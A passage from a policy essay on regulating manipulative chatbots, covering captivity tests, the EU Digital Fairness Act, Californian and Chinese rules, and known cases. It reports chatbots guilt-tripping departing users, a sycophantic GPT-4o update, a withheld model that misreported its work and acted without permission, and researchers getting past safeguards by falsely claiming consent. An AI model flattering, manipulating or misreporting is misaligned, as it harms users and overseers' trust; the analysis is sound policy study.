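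People who post under a protest hashtag are likely to be unusually attached, and some post often. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a broader comparison by De Freitas and other researchers, who studied 54,861 posts in Reddit communities about ChatGPT and Replika. They compared the 30 days before and after a major update to each product. Replika's update, in February 2023, removed erotic roleplay.

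| | ChatGPT (August 2025) | Replika (February 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 20% | 13% |
| Negative posts after the update | 33% | 38% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | 15% | 20% |

The reaction was stronger among Replika users but similar in kind. A rule limited to products sold as companions would therefore miss some people with strong attachments.

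They may be a small minority. OpenAI (2026) said shortly before the retirement that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates how many people liked the model, because by then only paying subscribers could choose it. Even so, 0.1% of several hundred million users is several hundred thousand people. Some were still campaigning eight months later, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. One campaigner wanted OpenAI to release the trained model so that the company would not have to keep running it.

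None of these studies measured how many people left. Someone who protests may be captive or may cancel the next day. It is also unclear whether the update made ChatGPT worse. GPT-5 was reportedly colder but also less sycophantic, so some users may have been protesting a change that made the product less manipulative.

### Taking a chatbot's memory elsewhere

Practical ties are becoming easier to undo. Anthropic, for example, lets people bring their memories from another chatbot into Claude by asking the old chatbot to write down what it has stored about them and pasting the text into Claude. EU privacy law gives people the right to a machine-readable copy of personal data they have provided to a company. This should include what a user typed, but regulators' guidance excludes conclusions the company has drawn about the user, and those conclusions may be part of what makes a chatbot seem to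 know them.

Even users attached to an AI companion can sometimes switch providers. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who try to preserve a relationship through model updates by giving the chatbot detailed instructions or recreating the companion on another company's platform.

Moving a companion can be laborious, however. In July 2026, at least two major Chinese platforms removed user-created companions on the day new rules on humanlike AI took effect. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a Chinese feature about people who lost AI partners, describes some who took screenshots of years of messages or tried to export more than a million characters of text. One platform let users select conversations by hand and import them into a separate app, but a student with two years of messages found this unrealistic. Others did not try, because they felt that a companion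 on another system would not be the same one, even with the same memories.

Many people also use several assistants, which makes it easier to leave any one of them. But someone who uses three chatbots for work may still confide in only one. A regulator that counted accounts would conclude that this person had alternatives, even though the other two chatbots might not replace the one they confide in.

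### How could a regulator measure captivity?

The barriers to exporting data are the easiest part of captivity to measure. Testers could create accounts with a realistic history, move them to a rival and record how long the move took, what it cost and how much of the history the new chatbot retained. They could run this test before anyone suffered harm, and on a company of any size. It would measure only users' practical ties to a chatbot.

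Questionnaires could help measure emotional ties. Psychologists' dependence scales typically ask whether people have tried to cut down on something or feel distressed when they can't use it. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a newsletter summary of two studies of ChatGPT, reports that people who spent more time chatting tended to be more dependent on it. That doesn't show which caused the other, and the one controlled trial had no group that didn't use ChatGPT. For a legal trigger, a regulator would also have to decide what score counts as dependent and how many dependent users bring a company under the rule. An average score could hide a small group of users in serious difficulty.

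Company records show how many people leave after a service gets worse, for example after a price rise or a long outage. The regulator would have to subtract the number who leave in a normal month. It would also need to know whether people who stayed had considered leaving or hardly noticed the change.

A more precise method would adapt a test that competition authorities can use for free products, which measures whether users would leave after a small but lasting fall in quality. For a chatbot, the fall should be something neutral, such as slower replies, because extra guilt trips might themselves keep people online.

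In this invented example, a regulator tests an assistant with 60% of the market and a companion app with 1%. Each company randomly divides its users into four groups for three months. Some groups get slower replies, and some get free help moving their history to a rival.

| Share of users who leave (invented figures) | Large assistant | Small companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Normal service | 6% | 6% |
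| Normal service, with help to move | 7% | 9% |
| Slower replies | 16% | 8% |
| Slower replies, with help to move | 18% | 20% |

When people get help to move, slower replies drive away an extra 11% of users from each service (18 − 7 and 20 − 9). Both groups therefore dislike the delay about equally. Without help, slower replies drive away an extra 10% from the assistant but only 2% from the companion app. The cost of moving holds back about one in 11 of the assistant's dissatisfied users and nine in 11 of the app's:

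captivity = 1 − (extra departures without help ÷ extra departures with help)

This gives 9% for the assistant and 82% for the app. A captivity trigger set at 50% would cover only the app, while a dominance trigger would probably cover only the assistant.

The test has serious limits. Helping users move their data does not make leaving a companion less painful, so the most attached users might stay in all four groups, and the regulator might wrongly conclude that they did not mind the slower replies. Small companies might have too few users for reliable results. It would also be wrong to test a change that could cause real distress, such as a colder personality, so the regulator could study such changes only when companies made them for their own reasons.

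Market share is much easier to measure than captivity once an authority has defined the market. A captivity trigger might therefore need a simpler proxy, such as the export test combined with a survey of long-standing users. Companies could then reduce their measured captivity by offering good export tools, which would help users even if it took those companies outside the rule.

### Do people stay because they like the service?

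People who stay with a service may value it, and a law that treated loyalty as a warning sign would punish companies for making good products. In the invented example, only 9% of the companion app's users left even when they had help and normal service. Most of them seem to have been content, and their captivity mattered only when the service got worse.

Comparing groups can separate these users when the ties are practical. A long chat history makes leaving harder, and help with moving it makes leaving easier. Attachment is harder to classify, because the bond that makes leaving painful is also what the person values about the product. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can give people a sense of security and support. He thinks the risk is that it leaves them vulnerable to what the company does.

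Asking people what they want can help where their behaviour is ambiguous. In the farewell experiment, the researchers read 250 conversations in which people replied to a manipulative message. About 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people may eventually abandon an app if they realise it is manipulating them. But many were slow to leave even after saying they wanted to.

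People can value a companion chatbot and still want to use it less. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes a woman who considers herself married to a ChatGPT companion and is working with a therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) suggest that features which make a chatbot seem to want a relationship may appeal to people at first but fail to sustain their well-being, or even undermine it. A regulator could ask users how much time they want to spend with a chatbot and compare that with the time they actually spend. A large gap would be better evidence of a problem than long hours alone.

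How much the objection matters depends on the duty imposed. A ban on pleading with users who want to leave would hardly affect an honest app that people love, but annual audits could ruin it if it were small. A similar objection applies to market share, since companies often become large by offering something people like, but a dominant company can at least afford the audit.

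## What do rules that ignore both size and capability cover?

A lawmaker can ban a manipulative practice without measuring a company's size, its model's capability or how locked in its users are. Consumer law already works this way. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the EU's current directive on unfair commercial practices as covering "all types of traders", including those outside the EU that target consumers inside it. Other rules apply to anyone with a particular financial incentive, or to anyone who offers a particular kind of product, such as a companion chatbot.

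### The proposed ban on manipulative interfaces

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the directive with a regulation, which applies in every member state without national laws to implement it. The Act would keep most of the existing rules and add a chapter on digital markets.

Article 10(1) would ban traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces "in a manner that is likely ...", or that is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, whereas the similar ban in the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms.

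The AI Act's ban on manipulation probably wouldn't protect the user who stayed online for an extra 20 minutes because a companion app pleaded with him, since he lost only a little sleep. Article 10, by contrast, does not require significant harm, and an authority would only have to show that the interface was likely to manipulate people. It also wouldn't matter that he bought nothing, because Article 3(3) would make continued use of a service a "transactional decision", as Sibony and colleagues point out. Until now, that reading has rested on interpretation of the directive.

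However, a company could argue that the chatbot's words are not part of its "interface". If a court agreed, the authority could still use the older rules against aggressive practices, including undue influence, but it would have to prove that the app put pressure on the user. The proposal also defines dark patterns as interfaces designed to deceive or manipulate consumers (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*), and a company can't tell from this definition whether a sad goodbye is manipulative.

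### Ten blacklisted designs

The proposal would also blacklist ten designs as unfair in all circumstances, so an authority would not have to prove any effect on consumers. 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, lists all ten from a leaked draft. Four concern forms and prices: hiding a price or renewal terms, pre-ticking boxes for extras, using confusing double negatives, and making it much harder to cancel than to sign up. The other six could also occur in a conversation.

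| Blacklisted design | How a chatbot might do it (invented examples) |
|---|---|
| Falsely suggesting that the user has no other choice | "You can only keep your chat history if you upgrade" |
| Making false or poorly qualified claims about stock or popularity | "Almost everyone your age has bought this" |
| Stressing scarcity repeatedly during checkout | Mentioning low stock in every message until the user pays |
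| Presenting a refusal as the wrong choice | "So you don't care about your health?" |
| Repeatedly asking the user to reverse a decision | Offering the same subscription again after each refusal |
| Faking a notification that someone has contacted the user | An alert that a companion "has left you a message" when it hasn't |

The list fits shopping better than companionship. A chatbot that pleads once with a user who says good night may not breach any of the ten entries, though a second and third plea could count as repeatedly asking the user to reverse a decision. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people kept talking longest when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. That tactic isn't on the list, so an authority would have to bring the case under the general ban.

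Under Article 10(3), the Commission could add designs to the blacklist without new legislation. This would suit chatbots, because companies can change their tactics quickly. But the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the Parliament and the Council, and according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a dispute is likely over whether new outright bans count as essential elements. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power and would extend it to unfair practices offline.

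### An off switch for simulated relationships

Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate EU proposal on children, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions as features that Article 17 covers. In the leaked draft, the AI interactions were those that simulate a personal relationship to encourage people to keep using the service.

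Companies would mostly have to let adults turn addictive features off. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer's experience. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, argued that many adults like some of these features, such as streaks that help them exercise or learn a language. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, replies that people can enjoy a service without wanting the company to keep testing how to keep them on it. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. People who answer consultations are not typical consumers, but the Commission chose a weaker rule than most of these supporters wanted.

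An off switch works for someone who already knows they want less of a feature. It works less well for someone attached to an AI companion, who would feel they were switching off a friend. If the switch turns off the whole simulated relationship, a user who enjoys the companionship but dislikes the guilt trips has to give up one to escape the other. A separate switch for pleas and unprompted messages would be more useful, although it is hard to see why a company should be allowed to guilt-trip people until they find the setting.

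If the chatbot tried to talk users out of using the off switch, the company might breach Article 29, which forbids any conduct that undermines the new chapter. Domínguez de Olazábal also asks the Parliament and the Council to clarify that a company that offers an off switch can still breach the ban on manipulation.

The proposal would also change how authorities assess vulnerable consumers. Article 5(3) refers to disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal considers the test too demanding, because loneliness or exhaustion can change how people respond to pressure. A recently bereaved user would probably meet the test, but a lonely one might not.

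### Where size still counts

A company's size would affect its maximum fine. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which is €600,000 on a turnover of €10 million and €600 million on €10 billion. In cross-border cases, national authorities would need the power to impose fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

The scale of the infringement would also help determine who enforces the law. The Commission wants to limit its own investigations to "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". If a small companion app manipulated users in only one country, that country's consumer authority would handle the case.

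The proposal is not yet law, and the Parliament and the Council have only begun to discuss it. 东方财富网 reports that the German government objected to it in October 2026. Germany would rather amend the existing consumer directives and thinks the need for a regulation has not been sufficiently proven. The rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force, so if the negotiations took two years, companies would have to comply from about the end of 2029.

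### When a shopping agent is paid for its advice

Article 26 covers AI agents that buy things. It would apply to any trader that offers consumers an "automated system", meaning software that can take actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026), by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, explains that when people first use an agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, only purchases that meet criteria they set, or none. They could change this choice at any time.

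Article 26(4)(b) makes an exception to that choice when the provider has a conflict of interest. In this invented example, a user asks an agent for running shoes:

1. The user has told the agent to buy anything under €100 without asking.
2. The agent finds one pair for €80, whose seller pays the agent's provider nothing, and another for €95, whose seller pays the provider €8 for the suggestion.
3. If the agent picks the €80 pair, it can buy them at once.
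4. If it picks the €95 pair, it must disclose the payment and wait for the user to confirm, although the user had waived confirmation.

The provider's incentive triggers the duty, which applies whether the provider is Amazon or a start-up, whether its model is strong or weak, and whether the shoes are good or bad. An authority can check for a commission in contracts and payment records, without interpreting thousands of conversations. In the first section's formula, a commission affects the chance that a system attempts manipulation. Triggers based on size and capability capture that chance poorly.

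The clause also covers conflicts of interest that involve no payment. The preamble's examples include a merchant's product preferences, so a retailer whose assistant favoured the retailer's own brand would probably have to disclose that preference. Morozovaite's antitrust argument would require proof of dominance and exclude payments from outside sellers, whereas Article 26(4)(b) has neither limit.

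William Fry's lawyers describe the clause as a duty of loyalty that makes autonomy "the privilege of the unconflicted". An agent funded by subscriptions could make purchases without interrupting its user, while one funded by commissions would have to ask first. That gives companies a commercial reason to avoid conflicts of interest, as long as users mind being interrupted.

Consumers may not care much about disclosures, and someone who receives the same notice with every purchase may confirm without reading it, as many people do with cookie banners. Disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers whom the researchers paid more for high estimates. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough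 to make up for it. In Affonso's simulation of AI shopping, consumers still lost out when they overrode half of the agent's recommendations.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, and began testing in the United States the following month with users of its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. It has since announced advertising in Europe.

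Article 26(4)(b) would cover little of this, because it applies when an agent proposes a contract. The table below applies it to four invented situations.

| What happens | Does the duty to disclose and ask apply? |
|---|---|
| The assistant books a hotel that paid for the suggestion | Yes |
| A labelled hotel advertisement appears under an answer, and the user books on the hotel's website | Probably not, because the assistant proposes no contract |
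| The answer itself favours hotels that advertise, and the user books elsewhere | Probably not |
| The assistant prolongs the conversation to show more advertisements | No |

Other rules cover some of the gaps. EU consumer law already bans undisclosed payment for a higher ranking in search results, and the Digital Fairness Act would keep this ban. The ban should apply to the third situation if a chatbot's answer counts as a search result. An authority could also treat the company's broken public promise as misleading.

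Article 12 of the proposal would ban companies from targeting advertisements based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. If someone told ChatGPT about their depression, OpenAI could not use this to show them an advertisement for a supplement. The Digital Services Act has a similar ban, but it applies to online platforms and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so Article 12 could close a gap. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the option the Commission preferred in its impact assessment also banned advertisements that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities more generally, but Article 12 leaves this out. Article 12 might therefore not protect someone who mentioned being lonely or short of money.

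The fourth situation is the hardest to deal with. A company that sells advertising can earn more when people talk to its chatbot for longer, even if no seller pays for any particular suggestion. Lawmakers could widen the trigger to include revenue that rises with time spent or messages sent. But this would cover most newspapers, games and video services that carry advertisements, so the duty would have to be light, such as disclosing whether the company trains or selects its chatbot's replies to prolong conversations. Lawmakers would also have to include subscriptions, because a companion app without advertising may still use pleading messages to keep users paying.

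### The Amazon Prime settlement

A very large dark-pattern case in the United States required no proof of market dominance. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) claims that it had enrolled people in Prime, its subscription service, without their consent and made it hard for them to cancel. The settlement consisted of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers, an average of about $43 each.

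The FTC relied mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. That law covers "negative option" sales, in which the seller treats a customer's silence as acceptance (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining negative option billing*). An online seller must disclose the terms clearly before it collects billing details, obtain the customer's informed consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC had to prove only that Amazon had failed to do these things. It did not have to define a market or show that Amazon had harmed a competitor.

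According to the FTC's complaint, cancelling Prime took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, and Amazon employees called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon settled a few days into the trial without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to give customers a clear button to decline Prime and an easy way to cancel.

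The same law applies to much smaller companies. Also in September 2025, the education company Chegg agreed to pay $7.5 million over claims that it had made subscriptions hard to cancel. Amazon's size increased the number of victims and the money at stake, but it did not affect whether the company had broken the law.

The case also shows how slowly consumer law can work. The FTC investigated for about two years before suing in June 2023. The settlement came to roughly 0.4% of Amazon's 2024 sales. A fine of 6% of those sales, the maximum under the Digital Fairness Act, would have been about $38 billion.

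A companion app would probably violate the 2010 law if its chatbot kept arguing with a user who was trying to cancel a paid subscription, because the user wouldn't have a simple way to stop the charges. But the law doesn't apply when someone says good night and the chatbot pleads with them to stay. The FTC could act under the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, though it usually can't obtain civil penalties for a first violation of that ban. In the EU, the proposed Act would restrict manipulative interfaces and make subscriptions easier to cancel, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026).

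### Laws for companion chatbots

Other lawmakers have written rules for a type of product. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. It has no user threshold, so it covers even a two-person start-up whose chatbot fits the definition. A general assistant may fit too, because the definition depends on what the system can do, not on how the company markets it.

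SB 243 requires chatbot operators to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

These duties barely address manipulation. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed that requirement. The farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' study would therefore generally remain lawful under SB 243 if the user knew the companion was a machine. California added a package of child-protection laws in September 2026. One of them, SB 1119, lets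 people sue chatbot operators for damages and lawyers' fees, according to *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR* (Gonzalez, 2026).

China has dealt with manipulation more directly. Its internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI services in December 2025, and the rules took effect in July 2026. The draft covered services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. It barred providers from using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions, and from designing services to addict users or replace social contact. It also required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

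The most relevant clause in the draft required a provider of emotional companionship to stop the service promptly when a user asked to leave, and not to obstruct them. A regulator could test this in minutes by saying goodbye to the chatbot and reading the reply. The regulator would not have to decide whether the user was addicted, whether the chatbot intended to manipulate or whether the harm was significant. The clause would cover guilt-tripping, pleading and probably hints that the chatbot has one more thing to say.

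The Chinese draft also used user numbers. A provider had to carry out an expensive security assessment when it launched a service, made major changes to it, or reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The ban on manipulation depended on the type of product and applied below these figures too. Both user thresholds were far lower than the EU's 45 million, although China has about three times as many people as the EU.

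The EU's proposed KIDS Act, which the Commission published in September 2026, would create a similar product rule for minors. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that providers of AI companions that minors can access would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would also cover general conversational chatbots. Roeingh asks how a provider can test for dependency that may appear only over time. The Chinese exit clause avoids this problem because compliance can be judged from a single reply.

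Rules for one type of product are easy to understand, but manipulation isn't confined to one type. Rules for companion apps don't cover a shopping assistant that falsely claims stock is low, and they place the same requirements on a companion app that treats its users well as on one that doesn't. Companies can also describe or redesign a product so that it falls outside the definition. California's definition makes this difficult because it depends on what a chatbot can do, but it also covers assistants that few people treat as friends.

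### A general duty of loyalty

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed a broader rule in 2016. The law treats doctors and lawyers as fiduciaries, who owe their clients duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, because they know far more about their clients than their clients know about them. Balkin argued that online companies that collect large amounts of personal data are "information fiduciaries" and should owe their users similar duties. They could still sell advertisements, but they could not win users' trust and then use what they had learned against them. Companion chatbots pose this risk.

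Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the idea in 2019. They doubted whether a company that earns its money by holding users' attention could be loyal to both users and shareholders, because its interests are opposed to the users' and its directors owe duties to shareholders. They also worried that the proposal would distract lawmakers from reducing the companies' market power. Khan later chaired the FTC, and under her it brought the Amazon Prime case using a narrow consumer statute instead of a general duty of loyalty. Article 26(4)(b) is similarly narrow. It identifies one conflict and prescribes what the provider must do about it, without requiring an agent to be loyal in everything.

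### Costs, vagueness and enforcement

The Commission estimates that the Digital Fairness Act would cost businesses €678 million a year and save consumers €13.7 billion, including the value of their time. Without the time, 东方财富网 puts the savings at €88.4 billion between 2025 and 2035, or roughly €8 billion a year, which is still more than ten times the cost. But these are the Commission's estimates for its own proposal, and they cover subscriptions, games and influencer marketing as well as dark patterns. They also don't show how the costs fall on small companies, which pay for legal advice out of much less revenue.

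Vague wording is again likely to be the main burden for honest small companies. A start-up that can't tell whether a warm goodbye counts as manipulative may make its chatbot colder than users want. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, objects that "addictive design" is an invented category without clinical evidence, and that defining features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use could classify books and television as addictive too (ITIF, 2026). The objection is strong against Article 17 but weaker against the blacklist or an exit rule, because neither depends on anyone being addicted.

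The more serious weakness is enforcement. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that consumer law often already prohibits deceptive design, yet these practices have kept spreading because authorities had to prove unfairness through complex assessments. Retailers' associations also want better enforcement, but in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), they call on lawmakers to focus on this and on genuine gaps, and to avoid new burdens for businesses that comply.

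High maximum fines may not be enough to deter manipulation. Suppose manipulation raises a company's annual turnover by 3%, at no extra cost, and the fine is 6% of turnover. Over one year, the company would lose money on average only if its chance of being fined were above 50%. For a small app that few officials have heard of, the chance may be close to zero. Private lawsuits can help, as in California, but people who don't notice that a chatbot has manipulated them won't sue. A rule that covers every company also gives authorities far more products to inspect than a rule for seven gatekeepers, and they will never inspect most of them.

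## Which trigger would have caught the known cases?

Five known cases allow a rough test of the triggers: a ChatGPT update that flattered users, lawsuits over deaths linked to two chatbots, an undisclosed experiment on Reddit, a covert influence operation, and a model that OpenAI decided not to release. As far as is publicly known, only the lawsuits involved a court or regulator. The plaintiffs relied mainly on product liability, negligence and consumer protection law, which apply regardless of a company's size or its model's capability.

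### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, much more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

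The Decoder (2025) reports that OpenAI had given too much weight to immediate "thumbs up" ratings when training an update. Williams and Carroll had seen models learn to manipulate simulated users from similar feedback. Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of real users, who seemed to like it, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy.

How much harm the update did is unclear. OpenAI acknowledged risks to mental health and of emotional over-reliance. One widely reported reply praised hunger, but according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the user was only pretending to have an eating disorder. Users complained publicly, and OpenAI reversed the update without an order from any authority.

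### The lawsuits over deaths

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its two founders and Google, alleging that the companion app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. The founders had recently returned to Google in a deal that brought the start-up $2.7 billion, according to Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

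In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including one under Florida's consumer protection law. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, and Garcia withdrew the case for good on 15 October. Three other family suits against the company ended that month. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), which an app maker compiled from court files, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October.

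Character.AI was popular but financially weak. It had about 28 million active users, but its monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million, about half of its monthly spending on computing in 2025. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) first reported these figures, and *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises them. The company first built its own models, then cut costs by adapting models that other developers had released. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and says in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it will close the platform if it receives no suitable bid.

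The suits against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October in separate but coordinated cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares those cases with earlier claims against Meta. No court has yet ruled on the states' claims. Families and individual users have sued too. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI has denied responsibility in an earlier case over the death of a 16-year-old.

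### The experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members where people go to have their opinions challenged. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and nobody had agreed to take part in an experiment. Some of the AI accounts posed as a trauma counsellor or a survivor of sexual assault. For some comments, the researchers used a second model to guess the other person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts so that the reply could appeal to them.

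The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all among the leading models of the time. According to their draft paper, the models' comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. There is no evidence of lasting injury, but the experiment deceived people and gave them no choice about taking part, which Akbulut and colleagues would count as process harm.

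The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterwards. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

### An influence operation for hire

In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used its Claude models to run political influence campaigns for several clients. The operator controlled more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote material for them and decided when each should like, share or comment on other people's posts.

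The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic did not show that the campaigns had changed anyone's opinion or vote. It banned the operator under its own terms of use. The operator had no product that the public used, so it had effectively no market share.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks alone, but that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more often went ahead without asking for permission.

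The case belongs here only if this kind of dishonesty counts as manipulation. A model that falsely reports finishing a task misrepresents information and may lead the user to make a worse decision, so the behaviour could fit El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. However, OpenAI has not said that the model tried to change users' beliefs about anything beyond its own work. The model had no public users.

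No law required OpenAI to shelve the model. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had described a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which a model must pass before employees can use it. Deception is not one of the three capabilities that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks, so the decision did not depend on a threshold in that framework.

### How the triggers perform

In the table, "caught" means the trigger would have placed a duty on someone able to prevent the behaviour. For a conduct rule, it means the behaviour would probably have broken the rule. The test applies regardless of national borders or when laws took effect, and it treats the allegations in the lawsuits as true. The lawsuits are in two rows because Character.AI and OpenAI are such different companies.

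The thresholds are the ones discussed earlier: 45 million monthly users in the EU for reach, 10^25 FLOP for capability, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses for risk tiers.

| Case | Whose aim | Dominance | Reach | Captivity | Capability | Risk tier | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | No one's | Unclear | Caught | Unclear | Caught | Missed | Unclear |
| Character.AI lawsuits | Deployer's (alleged) | Unclear | Missed | Unclear | Unclear | Missed | Caught |
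| ChatGPT lawsuits | Deployer's (alleged) | Unclear | Caught | Unclear | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Reddit experiment | Outside user's | Missed | Unclear | Missed | Caught | Missed | Unclear |
| Influence operation | Outside user's | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No one's | Missed | Unclear | Unclear | Caught | Missed | Missed |

The capability trigger does best, with five cases caught and none clearly missed. This is surprising, since earlier evidence suggested that a model's size is a poor predictor of how often it manipulates. But a trigger can cover a model even if the resulting duties prevent no harm, and many of the table's entries are open to dispute.

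**Dominance.** No competition authority has decided whether a chatbot maker is dominant. ChatGPT was the best-known assistant, but people could try a rival for free. Character.AI had many more users than Replika, so it might have been dominant in a market limited to companion apps. Its losses suggest that it had little control over prices, though a start-up may also lose money on purpose to grow. Google was far more powerful, but it told the court in Garcia's case that it had neither made nor distributed the app. GPT-6.1 Astra counts as missed because antitrust law deals with what companies do in a market, and OpenAI never put the model on the market.

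**Captivity.** Nobody has measured how hard it was for users to leave Character.AI or ChatGPT. A trigger based on the average user might miss both companies even if every allegation is true. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the relevant users would have been ChatGPT's. In the Reddit experiment and the influence operation, people could stop reading.

In April 2025, ChatGPT as a whole was almost certainly above the reach threshold, but its search function alone was just below it. The threshold would therefore have missed the flattering update if regulators had counted only search users, as the Commission later did. Character.AI was clearly below the threshold, since even its worldwide user count was lower.

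The Zurich researchers and the influence operator had no users of their own and exploited platforms that did. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to consider fake accounts and automated misuse when they assess risks. Facebook and X already had this duty when the influence operation took place, but the Commission did not designate Reddit until August 2026. The Act also requires a very large service to assess risks before it adds a function likely to have a critical effect on them. It is unclear whether replacing one model with another counts as adding such a function, so it is also unclear whether a trigger based on reach would have caught the GPT-6.1 Astra case.

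GPT-4o's estimated training compute was above the capability threshold both before and after the flattering update. A capability trigger could therefore have required OpenAI to test the model, but it could not have distinguished the good version from the bad one. OpenAI would still have needed a test for sycophancy.

Character.AI has not published the training compute of its models. After it switched to adapting other developers' models, those developers would probably have kept most of the duties.

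The Reddit experiment shows how a deployer can defeat safeguards in a capable model. The researchers falsely told the models that participants had given informed consent. Meta had also made Llama 3.1 405B available to download, so it could not see how the researchers used it. Anthropic, by contrast, found and stopped the misuse of its model in the influence operation. That is the best evidence among these cases for putting duties on developers, though Anthropic acted voluntarily and an operator it has banned can move to another model.

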